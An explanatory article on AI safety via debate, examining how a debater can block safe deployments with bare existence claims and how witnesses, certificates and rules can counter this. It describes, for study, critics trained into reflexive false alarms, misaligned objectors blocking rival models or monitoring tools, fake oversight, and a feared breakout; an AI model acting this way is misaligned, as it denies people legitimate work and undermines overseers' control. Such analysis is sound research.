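# Unproven existence claims as a way to block safe deployments and good plans in AI debate

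## What is an existence claim in an AI debate, and who has to prove it?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker model, who decides which of them won. The debaters can know far more and reason far better than the judge, but the judge only has to follow the argument down to a point small enough to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to get reliable supervision from people or models weaker than the system they supervise.

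An overseer often wants to know whether something exists, such as an input that would make a system cause harm or a better plan than the one proposed. A debater may be able to block a deployment or a plan just by claiming that one exists. How much weight that claim deserves depends on who has to prove it. The theory of debate clearly assigns this burden, but debaters arguing in ordinary language can easily ignore it.

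### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following a plain-language instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model practises against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did to master Go. After training, the system can answer questions without running a debate each time.

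Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. The intuition is that a liar has to defend a whole false story, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw in it.

OpenAI's researchers tested debate informally with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters see the photograph but the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel, which is always shown truthfully. For example, the honest debater might point to a small rectangle and say its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. But if it were grass, there should be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to explain why there isn't. Eventually the dispute narrows to one pixel. The honest player usually won, and according to OpenAI's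 *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the proposal, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

A more controlled test used images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of the digit, the classifier named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. In those games, the liar had to announce in advance which wrong digit it was arguing for, a rule that matters a good deal for existence claims. When Irving and colleagues dropped the rule, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%, so the liar was harder to beat when it didn't have to commit to a specific answer.

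### Witnesses and existence claims

An existence claim is a claim that there is at least one thing of a given kind, for example that some input makes this system cause harm, or that some plan is better than this one. A witness is a concrete instance that proves such a claim once someone has checked it. In these examples, the witness would be the better plan or the harmful input, which the judge can feed to the system to see what happens.

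A universal claim is a claim that everything of a given kind has some property. Denying an existence claim means making a universal one, so someone who denies that a harmful input exists is claiming that every input is safe. In a debate over deployment, one debater, the Proponent, argues that the system may be deployed or the plan carried out, and the other, the Objector, argues against it. The Objector needs only one bad case, while the Proponent's claim covers all cases, including ones nobody has thought of.

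Some real arguments for deployment take this universal form. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a sketch of an "alignment safety case", an argument that a system will not take actions on its own that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. This claim has to hold in every situation the system might meet.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a witness precisely, using a definition from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Let *x* be a yes-or-no question and *M* a checking procedure that can consult human judgement and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. The question has a witness structure if the answer to *x* is yes exactly when there is a witness *w*, of length polynomial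 in the length of *x*, such that *M* accepts the pair (*x*, *w*). The paper gives a plan written in natural language as an example of *w*, and suggests that such problems are arguably the most important ones for oversight.

The definition requires that the witness be reasonably short and that someone be able to check it. A prompt that makes a chatbot print a stolen password easily meets both requirements. A harm that appears only after a year of interaction with thousands of users may not, because the input would have to include that whole year of interaction.

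### "There exists" and "for all" as moves in a game

Logicians worked out who should name the object in an existence claim long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Logic and Games*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen, reports that Charles Sanders Peirce suggested in 1898 that the difference between "some" and "every" lies in who gets to choose the object. Leon Henkin and Jaakko Hintikka later built games on the same idea, in which one player defends a sentence and the other attacks it. The defender chooses the *x* if the sentence begins "there is an *x*", and the attacker chooses it if the sentence begins "for every *x*". Negating a sentence makes the players swap roles. For sentences of standard first-order logic, the defender has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true.

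The Objector has to name the harmful input whether they are defending their own existence claim, "some input causes harm", or attacking the Proponent's universal claim, "every input is safe", so rewording the question does not move the burden. The Proponent never has to go through all the inputs, and only has to answer for the one the Objector picks. This makes the game attractive for oversight, because a claim about more inputs than anyone could list becomes a dispute about one of them.

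Irving and colleagues illustrate the same rule with a claim that a better plan exists. Someone asks where to go on vacation, and Alice answers "Alaska". This is hard to judge on its own because there might be a better destination. Bob then answers "Bali", which is a witness for the claim "some destination is better than Alaska". If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, two moves are enough to find the best one. Bob can beat any lesser answer by naming a better destination, so Alice can only win by naming the best one first.

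If the judge cannot immediately rank the two places, the debaters argue about the witness itself. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Alice may not switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The Objector must also stick to one plan. A better plan has to survive the criticism that follows, so the claim is really "there is a plan such that, for every criticism, it still comes out ahead". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* explains that a sentence of this form requires the same witness to work against every choice by the other side. An Objector who produces a new plan after each criticism has not met this requirement.

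Longer debates simply add more of these alternations, and this gives debate its theoretical reach. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long it runs. By a standard theorem, any such question *q* can take the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

where ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for all", the number of alternations is polynomial, and *H* is a quick test that returns yes or no. Let the judge run *H*. Let one debater choose the value after every ∃ and the other the value after every ∀. If the whole formula is true, some choice of *x*₀ leaves a true remainder, so the first debater makes that choice and can keep the remainder true at every later turn, until *H* returns yes. If the formula is false, every choice of *x*₀ leaves a false remainder,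 and the second debater can keep it false in the same way. With best play the debater who is right wins. The converse holds too, because a computer with polynomial memory can search through every line of play in such a game, which is why people write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE. By comparison, a judge who checks a single answer with nobody arguing against it reaches only NP, the questions whose "yes" has a quickly checkable witness.

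Counting primes is an example. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) contains a proof that for any question debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about log *n* places in the transcript, where *n* is the length of the question.

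All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is especially important for existence claims. An Objector with unlimited computing power will find a harmful input if there is one, so if it names none, the judge may conclude that none exists. If a real model names none, the judge can conclude only that the model didn't find one, and there may also be good reason to suspect a danger that the model cannot locate. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

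Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the theory more realistic by requiring the honest debater to win with only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with no such limit. If the theory assumes that both sides have unlimited computation but real debaters don't, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that neither side can feasibly locate. In their protocol for existence claims, the debater who makes the claim must output the witness as its first move. The two sides then argue over whether the checking procedure accepts it. When human judgement is deterministic, the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the full check would be. But the theorem assumes that the honest debater has been given the witness, and it doesn't cover the work of finding one. Its guarantee therefore applies to an Objector only if they already hold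 the dangerous input, not if they merely believe that one exists.

### Proof without a witness

A debater can sometimes prove that something exists without producing a witness, meaning a specific example of it. For instance, London has roughly nine million inhabitants, and nobody has more than a million hairs on their head. If we number boxes from zero to one million and put each Londoner into the box that matches their hair count, there are more people than boxes. At least two people must therefore share a box, so they have exactly the same number of hairs.

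This proof is non-constructive, meaning that it establishes that something exists without identifying it. A judge can follow it in a minute and should be certain of the conclusion. Yet the debater who gave it cannot name the pair, and might have to count the hairs on many heads to find one. If the game accepted only named witnesses, an opponent who denied that any such pair exists would win.

The same reasoning can apply to AI systems, but it often proves less than it seems to. Suppose a safety filter reduces every request to a 64-bit summary and uses only the summary to decide whether to let the request through. There are far more possible requests than summaries, so some requests must share a summary, and the filter must treat those requests alike. An Objector can prove this without giving an example. But to show that the filter makes a mistake, the Objector must show that a harmful request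 and a harmless one share a summary. Counting alone can't show this, because the filter might keep one set of summaries for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. A judge who blocks the filter just because some requests must share a summary is relying on a sound proof that does not establish that the filter makes a mistake.

### What natural language lets a debater leave out

A bare existence claim is an existence claim made without a witness. Debaters can't make one in the formal game, because a turn after ∃ consists of writing down the object. In a natural-language debate, debaters can write any sentence, so one can claim "there is an input that makes this system leak its users' data" without giving the input.

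Barnes, Christiano and colleagues saw how much this kind of freedom helps a dishonest debater when they ran debates between humans at OpenAI in late 2019, mostly on tricky physics questions (*Writeup*). In the free-text debates, the dishonest side often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. The researchers responded with tighter rules, under which the debaters pick one disputed objection as the subject of the next round. This narrows the dispute but doesn't require anyone to produce an example, and "a harmful input exists" fits easily within the 250-character limit on objections.

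More recent instructions for AI debaters are often looser than that. The debater guidelines in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) call for both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, make winning the primary objective, and forbid conceding. They don't require a debater who asserts that something exists to exhibit it. Such a rule would not be hard to write. The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) count a mathematical solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, and warn that the debater may cite results that do not exist. But that rule applies to the side offering a solution, while the strategy discussed here is used by the side raising objections.

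A careful judge could ask for the witness even without a rule requiring it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether model judges check what a critic tells them, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, the critic helped by giving the judge concrete grounds for disagreement, such as an input on which the proposed program fails. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges' rate of checking dropped by tens of percentage points when a critic joined, and they treated its disagreement as testimony. An Objector facing such a judge has little reason to look for an input that makes the program fail.

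## How could a debater block a safe system just by asserting a danger?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort incoming patient messages by urgency. The system is in fact safe, and the hospital has to decide within a month. The Proponent presents the test results. The Objector answers that some message, with an unusual mix of languages and abbreviations, will make the system send a patient's records to a stranger, but it doesn't give the message.

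The Proponent now has to show that no such message exists. It can try thousands of mixed-language messages without a leak, but the Objector only has to reply that the right mixture wasn't among them. When the month runs out, the judge still can't check the claim and thinks a leak of medical records would be much worse than a delay, so the system stays out of use. If the developer later does the work to rule the claim out, the Objector makes a new one about very long messages. The hospital never gets to use the system, even though nobody ever shows that it is dangerous.

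This strategy doesn't seem to have an established name, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the judge's position by comparing two debates. In one, an honest debater gives a long, correct argument, and the opponent says that it contains fatal flaws but can't say where. In the other, a dishonest debater gives a long, obfuscated argument, and the honest opponent can't find the false step. The two debates look almost the same to the judge, because nearly every step anyone checks is fine. A judge who learns to distrust long arguments because some are flawed will also distrust good safety cases.

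The outcome then depends on how the rules treat a claim that nobody can refute. In the original proposal, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes it, one debater's failure to refute an argument could count as reliable proof of the other's position. If the judge applies this rule to the Proponent's safety case, the Objector loses unless it can point to a flaw. But the Objector wins if the judge applies the rule to the claim "a harmful message exists", because the Proponent can't refute it. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can also use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. A draw blocks the system if it stays switched off until somebody wins.

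### What ten claims cost

Suppose the Objector needs an hour to come up with a plausible claim, and the Proponent's side needs 200 hours of testing and analysis to rule it out. With these invented figures, ten claims would take the Objector 10 hours and the Proponent's side 2,000, about a year of full-time work for one person.

The ratio stays at 200 to 1 however many claims there are, but an Objector can cause more delay by raising them one at a time. If all ten arrive together, ten people can each take one and finish in 200 hours, or five weeks. If the Objector holds back each claim until the previous one is settled, and the staff can't divide a single search among themselves, the same work takes fifty weeks.

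The original rules of debate also make it unwise for an Objector to raise all its claims together. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by pointing out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Under that rule, an Objector that makes ten claims in one debate loses as soon as the Proponent refutes any of them, which takes 200 hours instead of 2,000. Competitive human debate, by contrast, rewards quantity because it penalises speakers who leave an argument unanswered. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) reports that many speakers in American policy debate talk at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. But Irving and colleagues' rule only decides who wins the debate. If the Proponent has ruled out one alleged danger and nobody has looked into the other nine, the hospital still has no good reason to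 switch the system on.

To keep speakers from saving up arguments, policy debate bars new ones in the last four speeches. In a comment on the same post, a former debater who now works on AI debate suggests a similar rule for AI debaters, under which an argument has to come in the first speech or respond directly to a new development. That would stop an Objector from announcing a new danger when the Proponent can no longer reply, but not from announcing one in the next debate. Policy debate also puts the burden of proof on the side that proposes a change, so a developer who copied all of its rules would make the Objector's job easier.

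### Four conditions

The strategy works best when four things are true:

1. The rules admit bare existence claims.
2. The system stays out of use while a claim is unresolved.
3. Refuting the claim is expensive.
4. The Objector loses nothing by making a claim that it never proves.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debates in which the debaters support their claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that a person can run. If the hospital required this, the Objector would have to attach the message that leaks the records, and no such message exists if the system is safe. The Objector could still attach weaker evidence, such as a paper about leaks in similar systems, and the judge would have to decide how much it proves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gives some reason for optimism.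 Its debaters could quote evidence, the judge could join the discussion, and obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, though the experimenters expected that harder questions might change this.

According to the FAR.AI talk, the judge should settle a debate with high confidence only when there is a fully satisfactory reason to, and may remain unconvinced even when one debater argued much better. This is sensible if the only goal is a correct answer. But a hospital has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime. If it keeps the system off by default, the Objector gets everything it wanted when the judge remains unconvinced. The hospital could instead run the system only on messages that contain no personal data. The Objector would then gain much less by stalling, but a system with a real defect would also stay in partial use. How long to wait, and on what terms, is a separate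 decision problem.

An asserted danger is hard to refute when there are too many possible inputs to check. If patients could only choose from a menu of 500 phrases, the Proponent could test all 500 and settle the question. Even when a full search is impossible, the Proponent may be able to use the Objector's failure to give an example as evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano note that their problem arises only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent could have shown a flaw if there were one. If a strong model spends a day on a thirty-line program and can't find a bug, there probably isn't one. Its failure to find a harmful message among billions of possible messages is much weaker evidence that none exists.

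Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem that they call looping. When the rules picked one of the debaters at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time it was picked, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. They solved this by making debaters give up a small part of their score to continue. An Objector that lost points for each new claim would have to choose its claims more carefully, and fines or deposits could increase the penalty. However, an Objector with a true warning would also lose points.

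### Leong's debate over releasing an AI

In 2019, Chris Leong proposed a debate that meets all four conditions. Two equally powerful AIs, A and B, argue in front of people who can press a "release" or "don't release" button. A tries to get itself released, B tries to prevent this, and each AI's utility function depends only on which button the people press. Leong hoped that B would be most convincing when it could point to a specific design flaw that the developers had missed. The developers would then fix the flaw, reset both AIs to prevent long-term ploys, and run the debate again. But if B has no real flaw to report, it can make one up in each rerun.

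Leong also wanted to give B an advantage in the debate, because AI researchers probably want to release what they have built and an unaligned A could exploit that. Giving A less computing time might not be enough. Leong suspected that the strength of arguments levels off as computing time increases, so A might argue nearly as well with a tenth of B's. More characters are almost always useful, so Leong proposed a tighter limit on the length of A's messages. Leong conceded that A might then never be released, because B would always find some trick to talk people out of it, and suggested relaxing the handicap gradually, while admitting that this was risky too.

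Later experiments suggest that message length can strongly affect who wins a debate. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a critic to argue that solutions to mathematics problems were wrong, with no limit on the length of its critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, which shifts the advantage in the opposite direction from Leong's proposal. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

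Several people objected to Leong's proposal in the comments. One pointed out that a handicap is no substitute for a debate that tends towards the truth. If B can win with tricks, longer messages give it more room for them. Another said that winning the debate should be necessary for release but not sufficient, because testing and patching only removes the flaws that the tests can detect. They also argued that each flaw found should reduce people's confidence in the process that produced the AI. This is a good reason to worry about a system with ten proven flaws, but it doesn't apply to ten unproven claims.

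The main dispute was about which mistake is worse. Leong took it as obvious that releasing a misaligned AI is much worse than withholding an aligned one. A commenter replied that the two mistakes are equally bad if there is a 50:50 chance of getting an aligned AI after withholding this one. More generally, if a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and *q* is the chance of a good outcome after withholding the AI, then releasing a misaligned AI loses *q* and withholding an aligned one loses 1 − *q*. Leong is right if *q* is close to 1, but the losses are equal when *q* is one half, and withholding an aligned AI is the worse mistake when *q* is lower. The commenter also imagined that somebody else is certain to release a disastrous AI next week. In that case *q* is zero, and it makes sense to release an AI with even a 1% chance of being friendly.

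Another commenter accepted that such emergencies could happen but thought developers would usually have time to make a few more changes first. That seems right for most products, including the hospital's. It is less clear for a tool that monitors other AI systems, because those systems keep running unmonitored while the tool is blocked.

### Wanting to win and wanting the block

An Objector can raise false alarms simply because its training rewards it for winning. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, debaters may choose what they argue for, so both can agree that a safe system is safe. Leong's debate and most experiments with AI critics fix the sides in advance, so when the system is safe, the Objector can win only by persuading the judge of something false.

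Training seems to push critics in this direction. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver didn't get. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, saw a more extreme version on competition mathematics. Their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, such as by repeatedly calling a proof incomplete. Calling a proof incomplete without saying what is missing is a bare existence claim. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates with an extra round, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend.

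The solver still got better at mathematics during this training, so the false alarms may not matter much to someone who only wants a good solver, but they matter a lot if the judge's verdict decides whether a system goes into use. Wells and colleagues blame the false alarms on the critic always gaining by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and on it having the last word. Developers can change both of these features of the game.

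A misaligned Objector may instead want the block itself, perhaps to prevent a rival model from replacing it or a monitoring tool from watching it. Leong's B wants the block by design, since its utility depends on the button. One commenter worried that such an AI might skip the debate, break out, and destroy any hardware that A could run on.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a debater a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective Ψ, which is something else it wants from the interaction. The debater maximises Φ + *λ*Ψ, where *λ* measures how much the latent objective matters to it. In their example, the debater has to find arguments that both win and leak information about an unrelated question. An Objector that wants to block a system only has to win, because winning produces the block. If a win and a block are each worth 1, a successful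 false alarm is worth 1 + *λ* to this Objector and only 1 to one that just wants to win. A penalty that deters ordinary overeager critics may therefore be too small to deter an Objector that wants the block.

But a biased overseer doesn't always gain from blocking. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a weak monitor that must approve or reject a stronger AI. The best action for people, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI can see *θ* but picks *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The monitor has its own bias, *w*, and wants *θ* + *w*. If it rejects the AI, the action is ½. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it wants, so people lose *b*² if the monitor approves and 1/12 on average if it rejects. The monitor approves only if (*b* − *w*)² is at most 1/12 + *w*².

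With *b* = 0.2 and *w* = −0.3, people would be better off with approval, which gives them a loss of 0.04 instead of about 0.083. The monitor rejects anyway, because its own loss would be 0.25 from approval and only about 0.173 from rejection. Yet if the strong AI has no bias, the monitor always approves it, however biased the monitor is, because the fixed action does nothing for the monitor's own aims. Suppose instead that the fixed action suited the monitor, at ½ + *w*, a case that Bergemann and colleagues don't consider. By the same arithmetic, a monitor with a bias of more than about 0.29 in either direction would reject even a perfect AI. The default likewise suits a misaligned Objector when the system under debate is a monitoring tool, since blocking it means no monitoring.

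A single debate may not reveal which kind of Objector the overseer faces, but a series of debates might. An Objector that only wants to win has a reason to attack every system it faces, while one with its own agenda may object less to systems that don't threaten it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from strategic behaviour by AI models, includes a related pattern called fake oversight, in which a model deceptively approves unsafe successors that share its goals. One warning sign it lists is a series of favourable reports on models that behave like the evaluator. The equivalent sign for blocking would be repeated alarms about models that behave differently from the evaluator.

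Overseers could also test for this directly. A commenter on Leong's proposal suggested having another AI produce thousands of subtly flawed variants of A, to see whether the debates reject them. Overseers could look for false alarms by using harmless systems instead, some of them monitoring tools and some of no interest to the Objector. If the Objector raised more false alarms about the monitoring tools, that would be evidence that it had a motive beyond winning, provided the overseers had checked that those tools weren't easier to criticise.

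## Why does refuting such a claim cost more than making it?

The hospital's Objector needed one hour to make a claim that took the Proponent's side 200 hours to rule out. Those figures are invented, but the gap can be far larger in real searches. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route that visits each of 24,978 places in Sweden once and returns to its starting point. Anyone with the data could confirm its length of 855,597 units by adding up the distances. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, researchers needed another fourteen months to prove that no route is shorter, and the full computation took about 85 years of processor time, spread over many machines. An Objector who said in March 2003 that a shorter route existed would have been wrong, but nobody could have proved it until May 2004.

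### One case against all of them

The question "Is there a route shorter than 855,597 units?" is in NP because a shorter route would be a quickly checkable witness for "yes". The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" has such a witness. "Is every route at least 855,597 units long?" is in coNP because one shorter route would show that the answer is "no". If people can recognise harm by running a system on an input, then "Does some input cause harm?" is an NP question and "Is every input safe?" is a coNP question.

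The Proponent must find out that no harmful input exists and then convince a judge who can't repeat the search. Nobody has an efficient general method for finding out. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Convincing the judge may be hard even for a Proponent that already knows the answer. If NP and coNP are different classes, some true claims of absence have no short proof. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

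It is no longer safe to assume, as people sometimes do, that ruling out every case must take exponential time. That assumption rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about a standard NP problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some setting of true/false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables (or their negations) to be true. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some constant above zero. OpenAI proved this false in October 2026. The new algorithm also counts the solutions, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, so it recognises formulas that have none.

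This doesn't help an overseer much yet. The main part of the running time is 2 raised to the power *c* · *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), where *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 970,000, compared with a million for trying every setting. A formula that describes an AI system also needs variables for the system's intermediate steps, so it has far more variables than the input has bits.

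### What random testing can rule out

Suppose a randomly chosen message makes the hospital's system leak records with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *e*^(−*pn*). This bound falls to 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So about 3/*p* clean tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the Proponent needs about three million clean tests.

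If a person spends a minute reading each reply, three million tests take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Even if every test is clean, a hospital that handles a million messages a year could still expect up to one leak a year. The result also holds only for messages like the ones tested. If the Objector's claim is about an unusual mix of languages that is almost absent from the test set, three million clean tests are weak evidence against it.

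Still, an Objector that says how common the danger is has made a claim that a known number of tests can refute. For example, refuting "At least one message in ten thousand leaks records" takes about 30,000 tests. No such number exists for "Some message leaks records", because the failure rate could be as low as one message among all possible ones.

For example, the system might leak records only when a message begins with one particular string of 128 bits, about 16 characters of plain text. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion tests a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them, or about 10⁻²⁰ of the total. If none of those tests caused a leak, the 3/*p* rule would show that fewer than one random string in about 10¹⁸ does. That is more than enough to rule out accidental leaks, but someone who planted the string could still use it.

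### A table that neither debater can search

After any failed search, one can suspect that a cleverer searcher would have succeeded. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a problem in which cleverness doesn't help. The paper uses it to prove a theorem about privacy, but the problem is also a clean model of an existence claim.

One example is a table with 2ᵐ rows and *m* columns, where every entry is a random bit and the claim is that some row is all zeros. Chiesa and colleagues compare the rows to molecules and the columns to laboratory tests, with a zero for each test the molecule passes, so the claim is that some molecule passes every test. The witness is the row's label, and a judge who has it needs to read only *m* bits to check the claim.

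Each row is all zeros with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ rows, the table has one all-zero row on average, but it may have none or several. The probability of none is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ) raised to the power 2ᵐ, which approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.368, as *m* grows. With ten columns and 1,024 rows, it is 0.3677. The claim is therefore false about 37% of the time and true about 63%.

Suppose a debater inspects some of the rows and finds a one in each. This tells the debater nothing about the remaining rows, because the rows are independent. If *f* is the fraction of rows inspected, the chance that the table has no all-zero row is now about *e*^(*f* − 1). With 128 columns, a debater who inspects a billion rows a second for a century covers only about 10⁻²⁰ of the table, so the chance stays at about 37%, unchanged to about twenty decimal places. To become 95% sure that no all-zero row exists, the debater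 has to inspect about 95% of the table.

If the Objector says the row exists and the Proponent denies it, both are guessing. The judge can listen to them at length and still have no better estimate than the original 63%.

Even a Proponent that has read the whole table can't easily convince the judge. Suppose the judge reads only some of the rows before accepting a proof that no row is all zeros. If one of the unread rows were changed to all zeros and the Proponent sent the same proof, the judge would see the same bits and accept a claim that is now false. To prevent this, a proof has to point to a one in each of the 2ᵐ rows. Picking rows at random doesn't help much, since a judge who reads half the rows misses the altered one half the time.

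Ordinary software can contain such a table. Suppose a program applies a cryptographic hash function to the first 128 bits of each message and leaks the records if the result equals a stored value. Each possible opening is a row, and the 128 comparisons with the stored value are the columns. If the hash function behaves like a random one, there is a 37% chance that no message triggers the leak, and someone who reads the code can't tell whether one does. In practice the judge would tell the developer to delete the line that checks for the stored value, but a neural network that had learned something similar might have no such line.

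The table is hard to search because its rows are unrelated. Chiesa and colleagues note that their result assumes independent random outcomes. But real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, and an AI system usually treats similar inputs alike. If the Proponent can prove such a regularity, it can rule out many cases at once.

### When absence has a short proof

A certificate of absence is a short, checkable proof that no instance of something exists. For example, suppose the Objector claims that 101 has a factor other than 1 and itself. The Proponent can refute this by giving the remainders when three powers of 2 are divided by 101. The remainder is 1 for the 100th power, 100 for the 50th and 95 for the 20th.

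The 100th power leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainders repeat in a cycle whose length divides 100. Every smaller divisor of 100 also divides 50 or 20, so a shorter cycle would have produced a 1 at the 50th or the 20th power. The cycle therefore has length 100 and includes every number from 1 to 100. If any of these numbers shared a factor greater than 1 with 101, that factor would divide every later remainder, including 1, which is impossible, so 101 is prime.

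Trial division is easier for a number this small, but it would take far too long for a prime with hundreds of digits. A certificate of this kind still works for such a prime. It must list the prime factors of the number just below the prime, each with its own certificate. Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate of this form.

The claim that a better plan exists can also have a short refutation. Suppose a hospital has 40 nurse hours and 50 doctor hours a week. A routine session takes two nurse hours and one doctor hour and treats five patients. A specialist session takes one nurse hour and two doctor hours and treats four patients. The Proponent suggests 10 routine and 20 specialist sessions, which use all the hours and treat 130 patients. The Objector claims some other timetable would treat more.

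Let *x* be the number of routine sessions and *y* the number of specialist sessions. Every possible timetable satisfies

2*x* + *y* ≤ 40 (nurse hours)

*x* + 2*y* ≤ 50 (doctor hours)

The Proponent doubles the first line and adds the second, which gives 5*x* + 4*y* ≤ 130. The left side is the number of patients, so no timetable can treat more than 130. The certificate is just the multipliers 2 and 1, and a judge can check it in a few seconds without looking at any other timetable. When the goal and the limits are linear and a best plan exists, linear-programming duality guarantees that some set of multipliers proves it is the best.

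The guarantee is weaker if the plan has to use whole numbers. With 41 nurse hours, the same multipliers give a limit of 132 patients, but the best timetable with whole sessions treats only 131, with 11 routine and 19 specialist sessions. The Proponent can rule out 132 with one more step, since it would require 10⅔ routine sessions. In large problems, closing the gap between the limit and the best whole-number plan can take most of the work.

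The Swedish researchers had a gap like this for almost a year. By June 2003 they couldn't yet refute the claim that a shorter route existed, but they had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. A better route could therefore save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. Eurasia Review recommends that practical systems report this kind of bound along with their best plan. A judge who has the bound can ignore a claimed improvement that is too small to justify a delay, even while the claim is unproven.

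However, a certificate only covers the plans that the model describes. If the Objector says that the hospital could treat more patients by hiring another nurse, the multipliers don't refute this, because the model assumes the limit of 40 nurse hours.

Verification tools for neural networks calculate bounds on what each part of a network can output over a range of inputs. Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1. One unit outputs *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same with −*x*, and the network adds the two outputs. The Objector claims that some *x* pushes the sum above 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which doesn't refute the claim. But if *x* is positive or zero, the second unit outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs zero, and the sum is again at most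 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the claim is false.

The number of cases can double with every unit that might be either on or off, so forty such units can give about a trillion cases. Tighter bounds make many of the splits unnecessary, but they take more computation, and the error from loose bounds accumulates from one layer to the next. The tools also need an exact definition of harm. "The sum exceeds 1.5" is exact, but whether a reply reveals a patient's identity depends on what the reader already knows. The method therefore suits a small controller with numerical inputs much better than the hospital's language system.

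### Proof without an Objector

An overseer could try to avoid unproven objections by dropping the Objector and asking a single model to prove that the system is safe. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed such protocols in *How to Avoid Debate*, but for a different reason. They worried that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful.

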